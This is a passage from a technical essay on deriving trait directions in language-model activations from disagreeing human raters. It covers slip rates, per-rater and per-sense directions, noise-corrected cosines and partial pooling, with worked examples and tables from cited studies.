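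Researchers could test whether a rubric clarifies a trait word or overrides raters' own standards by having the same people label each response before and after reading the rubric, then asking them whether it captures what they meant by the word. Raters who had found the word vague should adopt the rubric's answer as their own, while those with a different standard should be able to apply the rubric but still object to it.

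### What each reading implies for the labels behind a direction

If disagreement is mostly error, researchers should pool the labels and collect more responses. How many more depends on the retest kappa, which they can estimate by having raters repeat a small sample of their labels. At a retest kappa of 0.49, finding the direction for one rater's own standard takes about twice as many responses as it would if that rater made no errors.

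If the disagreement comes from a vague trait description, researchers should first rewrite the description. Some pipelines take their labels from instructions and use the judge only to filter, so the new wording has to go into those instructions as well as the judge's prompt. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label rests on. Someone who rejects one clause of a definition of manipulation could then remove the responses labelled under that clause and recompute the direction without new ratings.

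If raters apply different standards, researchers need to keep each person's labels and recruit enough people to find the less common views. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. If three raters were chosen at random for each response, about half of the responses would have no rater who holds a standard shared by 20% of people.

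It also matters how much of the disagreement is slips, because slips lower kappa without turning the direction. Take two raters who label different properties that often occur together, as in an earlier example. If the properties are equally common and move the activation equally far in perpendicular directions, the cosine between the raters' directions is

$$\cos = \frac{2\kappa^*}{1+(\kappa^*)^2}$$

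The raw hate-speech kappa of 0.29 gives a cosine of 0.54, which would put the two directions 58 degrees apart. With slips removed, $\kappa^*$ is 0.59 and the cosine is 0.88, which corresponds to 29 degrees. A researcher who treated all the disagreement as a difference in values would therefore overestimate the angle between the two raters' directions by a factor of about two.

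## Directions fitted to separate raters or groups

A researcher who keeps each person's labels can compute a separate trait direction for every rater, or for groups of raters who seem to mean the same thing by the trait word. No published study appears to do this with trait labels and a language model's activations. The closest precedent is in film recommendation, where fitting directions to groups of users recovered different senses of a word. Fitting a direction to one person takes more labels than most raters supply, so a useful first step is to test whether the raters' directions differ at all.

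### Senses of "funny" in a film recommender

A recommender system can learn a vector for each film and each user from star ratings, so that the dot product of the two predicts the user's rating. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for directions in the space of film vectors that match users' tags, such as "funny" or "violent". They distinguished disagreement about how funny a film must be to be tagged "funny" from disagreement about what "funny" means.

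For each user, the films tagged "funny" are positive examples, and the films that user tagged only with other words are negative ones. One of their best fitting methods, RankNet, looks for the direction $\phi$ that minimises

$$\sum_u\sum_{i\in P_u}\sum_{j\in N_u}\ln\big(1+e^{-\phi\cdot(x_i-x_j)}\big)$$

plus a penalty on the length of $\phi$. Here $x_i$ is a film's vector, and $P_u$ and $N_u$ are user $u$'s positive and negative films. Every comparison stays within one user, so a strict and a lenient user who rank films the same way don't conflict. Each user then gets a personal threshold along the shared direction, chosen to misclassify as few of that user's tags as possible.

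This is closely related to a difference of means. Starting from $\phi = 0$, the expression above falls fastest in the direction of a weighted sum of each user's difference of means. A researcher with several raters could therefore get similar protection against differences of degree by computing a difference of means for each rater and then averaging the results.

To find different senses, Göpfert and colleagues alternate between fitting directions and regrouping users:

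1. Choose a number of senses and divide the users into that many groups.
2. Fit one direction to each group's tags.
3. Move each user to the group whose direction puts the most of that user's pairs in the right order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing, which took at most five rounds.
5. Add another sense and start again, stopping when the extra sense barely improves accuracy.

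They tested this on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings with user-written tags. Since nobody knows the true senses of MovieLens tags, they created tags with known senses by merging existing ones. For example, "monsters" replaced "zombies" for some users, "ghosts" for others and "vampires" for the rest. The table gives the share of pairs that RankNet put in the right order.

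| Tag | One direction | One direction per sense |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three senses | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Simulated, one sense | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four merged MovieLens tags | 0.63–0.72 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Four film genres | 0.62–0.79 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Released in an odd year | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.21 for the merged tags and by at most 0.06 for the genres, on which users should mostly agree. It also rose by 0.09 for odd-year releases, a tag with only one possible meaning, so a gain of that size is not evidence that a tag has a second meaning.

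In another simulation, users shared one sense but had different thresholds. The correlation between the recovered and true rankings fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.671 for RankNet and from 0.569 to 0.566 for logistic regression on everyone's pooled tags. This agrees with the earlier derivation that differences of degree change a direction little.

The SoftAttributes data come closer to trait labelling. For each of 60 attributes, including evaluative ones such as "boring", "pointless" and "overrated", 100 raters compared up to ten films with a reference film. Göpfert and colleagues trained directions on the ratings of 80 raters at a time and tested them on the other 20. Allowing each attribute to have several senses raised the rank correlation with the test raters from 0.52 to 0.67, with about four senses per attribute. For directions trained on MovieLens tags, the correlation rose from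 0.20 to 0.39.

Those last gains may be inflated, because the test of tag-trained directions gave each rater the sense that best explained their comparisons and apparently scored the direction on the same comparisons. If two or three unrelated directions ranked 11 films at random, the best of them would have an average rank correlation of 0.13 to 0.20 with the rater's ranking, about the size of the gain from 0.20 to 0.39. A fairer test would use half of each rater's comparisons to choose the sense and the other half to score the direction.

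The method would need more care with a language model. The film vectors had 25 to 128 dimensions and came from people's ratings, so they mostly captured what makes people like a film. Whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year has little to do with that, and no method found a good direction for it. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions and encode many features unrelated to preference. If some raters or judges label by length, the algorithm could easily find a length direction and count it as another sense of the trait. The extra dimensions also make it easier to fit a direction to a small group's labeling mistakes, so testing on labels not used for fitting matters more.

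### Classifiers that learn about each annotator

Perspectivist researchers have mostly tried to predict individual labels, not to extract directions. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, introduced AART, a classifier that learns a vector $f(u)$ for each annotator and adds it to the vector $e(x)$ for the text. A classification layer shared by all annotators then predicts the label. If that layer is linear, as their description suggests, the score for a label is

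$$w\cdot\big(e(x)+f(u)\big) = w\cdot e(x) + w\cdot f(u)$$

The last term is the same for every text an annotator reads. AART therefore gives each annotator a separate threshold but not a separate direction, so it can represent differences in how readily annotators apply a label, but not in what they take the label to mean. Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with a multi-task model that learns a separate $w$ for each annotator, which amounts to a separate direction.

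The table gives F1 scores, calculated for each annotator and then averaged.

| Task | Average labels per annotator | Trained on majority labels | Separate directions | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Separate directions did worse than ignoring the annotators' differences. A few dozen labels are probably too few to determine a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. When Mokhberian and colleagues instead scored all the labels together, which gives more influence to annotators who labelled more, separate directions beat the majority-trained model on all three tasks. The number of labels per annotator may also explain why Ren and colleagues found that separate weights beat constants on their moral tweets, where 23 annotators labelled more than 35,000 texts between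 them. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish labelling noise from real disagreement, so careless annotators get their own vectors too.

Perspectivist models predict some annotators' ratings better than others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Within a dataset, the squared prediction error for an annotator rose by 0.025 with each standard deviation of extra disagreement with other annotators, where 1 is the square of the whole rating scale. The number of labels an annotator supplied made no significant difference to the error.

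Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret the higher error for annotators who disagree with others as a bias towards people with popular opinions. But annotators who often slip also disagree with others, and no model can predict a slip. Having the same people label the same items again would show how much of the extra error comes from slips. The finding about label counts doesn't show that a direction can be fitted to one person from few labels, because the 15 algorithms included simple averages and methods that share information between annotators.

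### Users, countries and cultures in language models

The closest work on language models is about which response a person prefers. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used activations from a reward model, a language model trained to score how good a response is. They represented each user's direction as a shared direction plus a personal deviation, both built from a small set of common directions, and fitted these directions to users' choices between pairs of responses.

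On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences from five countries, the shared direction predicted 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.0007, well within the uncertainty of 0.0019. The deviations didn't improve accuracy even for users with at least 250 pairs. They also gave no reliable gain on PRISM, another preference dataset with far fewer pairs per user.

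To check that their method could find personal directions, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with known preferences, who supplied an average of 240 pairs each. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices and the users' own directions predicted 91%. They also injected an artificial preference into PRISM's activations, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can recover strong personal directions from this amount of data, but it could still miss weak ones. A person's overall preference also mixes many traits, so the result doesn't show that people mean the same thing by "wisdom".

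Other researchers have built directions for individuals and countries without using trait labels. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) represents a user's writing style as a direction. *FleetPilot* (2026) uses a user's history to compute a new direction for each of their requests, and warns that a contrast between two sets of texts may not isolate the user's preference. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares its main method with a difference-of-means vector for each country. It computes this vector by asking the model to answer as someone from that country who holds a given value, and as someone who holds the opposite value. The vector therefore reflects how the model portrays people from that country, which may be a stereotype.

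*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares culture-specific vectors with a "universal" one that averages the vectors for other cultures. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) instead contrasts answers to the same dilemma in neutral language to get value directions that don't depend on any country. Neither study shows whether two groups labeling the same responses for the same trait would produce different directions.

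### Correcting the cosine for noise

Two raters' directions can have a low cosine because the raters mean different things or because both directions are noisy. Comparing each rater's direction with itself helps to distinguish these cases:

1. Have raters A and B label the same responses, and split the responses at random into two halves.
2. Compute a direction from each rater's labels on each half, which gives $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$.
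3. Average the cosines of $A_1$ with $B_2$ and of $A_2$ with $B_1$ to get the between-rater cosine, $\cos_{AB}$.
4. Take each rater's split-half cosine: $\cos_{AA}$ between $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $\cos_{BB}$ between $B_1$ and $B_2$.
5. Average each of these figures over many random splits, then compute

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{AB}}{\sqrt{\cos_{AA}\,\cos_{BB}}}$$

Suppose the between-rater cosine is 0.45 and both split-half cosines are 0.5. The corrected cosine is $0.45/\sqrt{0.5\times0.5} = 0.90$. The directions are 63 degrees apart before the correction and 26 degrees apart after it, so most of the apparent difference was noise. If the between-rater cosine were 0.2, the corrected value would be 0.4, and noise could not explain the gap.

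The correction works because independent errors add to the length of each estimated direction but, on average, not to the dot product between them. If $R_A$ is the share of A's squared length that comes from the true direction, then

$$\cos_{AB} \approx \cos\theta\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}, \qquad \cos_{AA} \approx R_A, \qquad \cos_{BB} \approx R_B$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the true directions. Dividing leaves $\cos\theta$. Random label errors also cancel, since they shorten a direction without turning it. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, identifies the split-half formula as a vector form of a correction that psychologists have used for correlations since 1904. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to compare two observers' decisions. It assumes that one observer's noise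 is unrelated to the other's and to either one's signal.

Using different halves for A and B in step 3 makes that assumption plausible. In an earlier example, two raters who differed only in their random slips labelled the same responses, and their directions had a cosine of 0.77. Because the two directions share chance features of those responses, correcting that figure would give about 1.2, which is impossible for a true cosine. The same inflation could hide a real difference between raters.

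The cosines must also come from samples of equal size. If the 0.45 came from all the responses, the split-half figures of 0.5 would be too low to compare with it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses a standard formula, $2r/(1+r)$, to convert a split-half correlation $r$ to its value for the full sample. Applied to these cosines, the formula raises 0.5 to 0.67, which lowers the corrected value from 0.90 to about 0.68.

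A corrected value well below 1 shows that the labels follow different features, but one of those features could be a bias. A value near 1 can occur when both raters share a bias, or when the suspected senses usually occur together. The test therefore needs responses in which the senses occur separately, like the moving-in reply. Very low split-half cosines make the corrected value unstable, so a researcher should also repeat the calculation on resampled responses to see how much it varies.

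### Labels per rater and partial pooling

The number of labels each rater must supply depends on how much responses vary within a class. Earlier examples described this variation with an assumed constant, $c = 20$. Varshney's measurements imply much smaller values, from 0.8 to 2.8 at different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. But they compare harmful prompts with harmless ones from a different dataset, and wise and unwise replies to the same question are probably much less distinct.

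The next table assumes balanced labels and a slip rate of 15%, which is what the retest kappa of 0.49 for hate speech implied.

| Split-half cosine wanted | Labels per rater if $c = 20$ | Labels per rater if $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 163 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 653 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 1,469 | 220 |

A rater in one of Mokhberian and colleagues' datasets might supply enough labels for the right-hand column, but usually not enough for the middle one. Rare traits would need more labels, because a rater would mark few responses as having the trait.

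Partial pooling makes better use of a small number of labels by combining a rater's own direction $\hat v_u$ with the group average $\bar v$:

$$\hat v_u' = \lambda\,\hat v_u + (1-\lambda)\,\bar v, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own direction, and $\tau^2$ is the average squared distance between the raters' true directions and the group average. More labels reduce $s^2$, so a rater's estimate starts close to the group average and moves toward the rater's own direction as labels accumulate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier preference models for estimating each user's weights in isolation and ignoring the uncertainty in those weights, two problems that partial pooling addresses.

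The table gives the cosine between each estimate and the rater's true direction. It assumes a split-half cosine of 0.5, true directions of equal length and a precisely known group average, which requires many responses as well as many raters.

| True cosine between raters | Rater's labels only | Group average | Partial pooling | Weight on the rater's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
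| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

In the worked example, where the corrected cosine was 0.90, the group average estimates a rater's own direction better than that rater's labels alone do, and partial pooling adds almost nothing. This could be why personal deviations didn't help in Eldagla and colleagues' study. Their method penalised large deviations, which is a form of partial pooling, but removing the penalty didn't help either.

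Partial pooling can harm a minority of raters. Suppose 80% of raters use one sense of a trait and 20% use another, and the two senses have perpendicular directions. With the same number of labels as before, pooling everyone towards one average raises the cosine for a majority rater from 0.82 to 0.95 but lowers it for a minority rater from 0.82 to 0.67. Average accuracy across all raters improves, so a researcher who checks only that would miss the harm. Grouping the raters by sense, as Göpfert and colleagues do, and then pooling within each group avoids this problem if the groups are right.

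### One averaged direction or several named ones

If the corrected cosines are close to 1, users can share one direction and set their own thresholds for how much of the trait they want to see or flag. If the cosines are well below 1 because people mean different things by "wisdom", a single "wisdom" setting doesn't let users choose which meaning they get. For example, someone who wants a prompt answer about her father moving in would get a response that partly answers her question and partly probes it.

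An averaged direction may also steer less reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when the activation differences in individual training pairs point in roughly the same direction as the final vector. Mixing two senses of a trait should reduce that alignment, although nobody appears to have tested this with disagreeing raters. Averaging also weakens detection. If the two senses have perpendicular directions, a response that shows only one of them scores 71% as high on the average as on its own direction. Running a separate detector for each sense would catch the response more easily and show the user which sense it fits.

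Once two senses of "wise" have directions, a few labels can be enough to match a new user to one of them, rather than several hundred. The user labels responses that one sense counts as wise and the other doesn't. With a slip rate of 15%, five such labels would identify the right sense 97% of the time. Users could also choose from written descriptions, such as "looks behind the question" and "gives a clear answer promptly". The grouping algorithm produces only groups and directions, so someone has to write those descriptions. A researcher can do this by reading the responses on which the directions differ most and asking the raters in each group why they chose their labels.

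The directions are better named after senses of a trait word than after countries or demographic groups. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely helped predict the ratings of people their model had not seen, so a user's nationality or age would be a poor guide to which sense of "wisdom" they mean.
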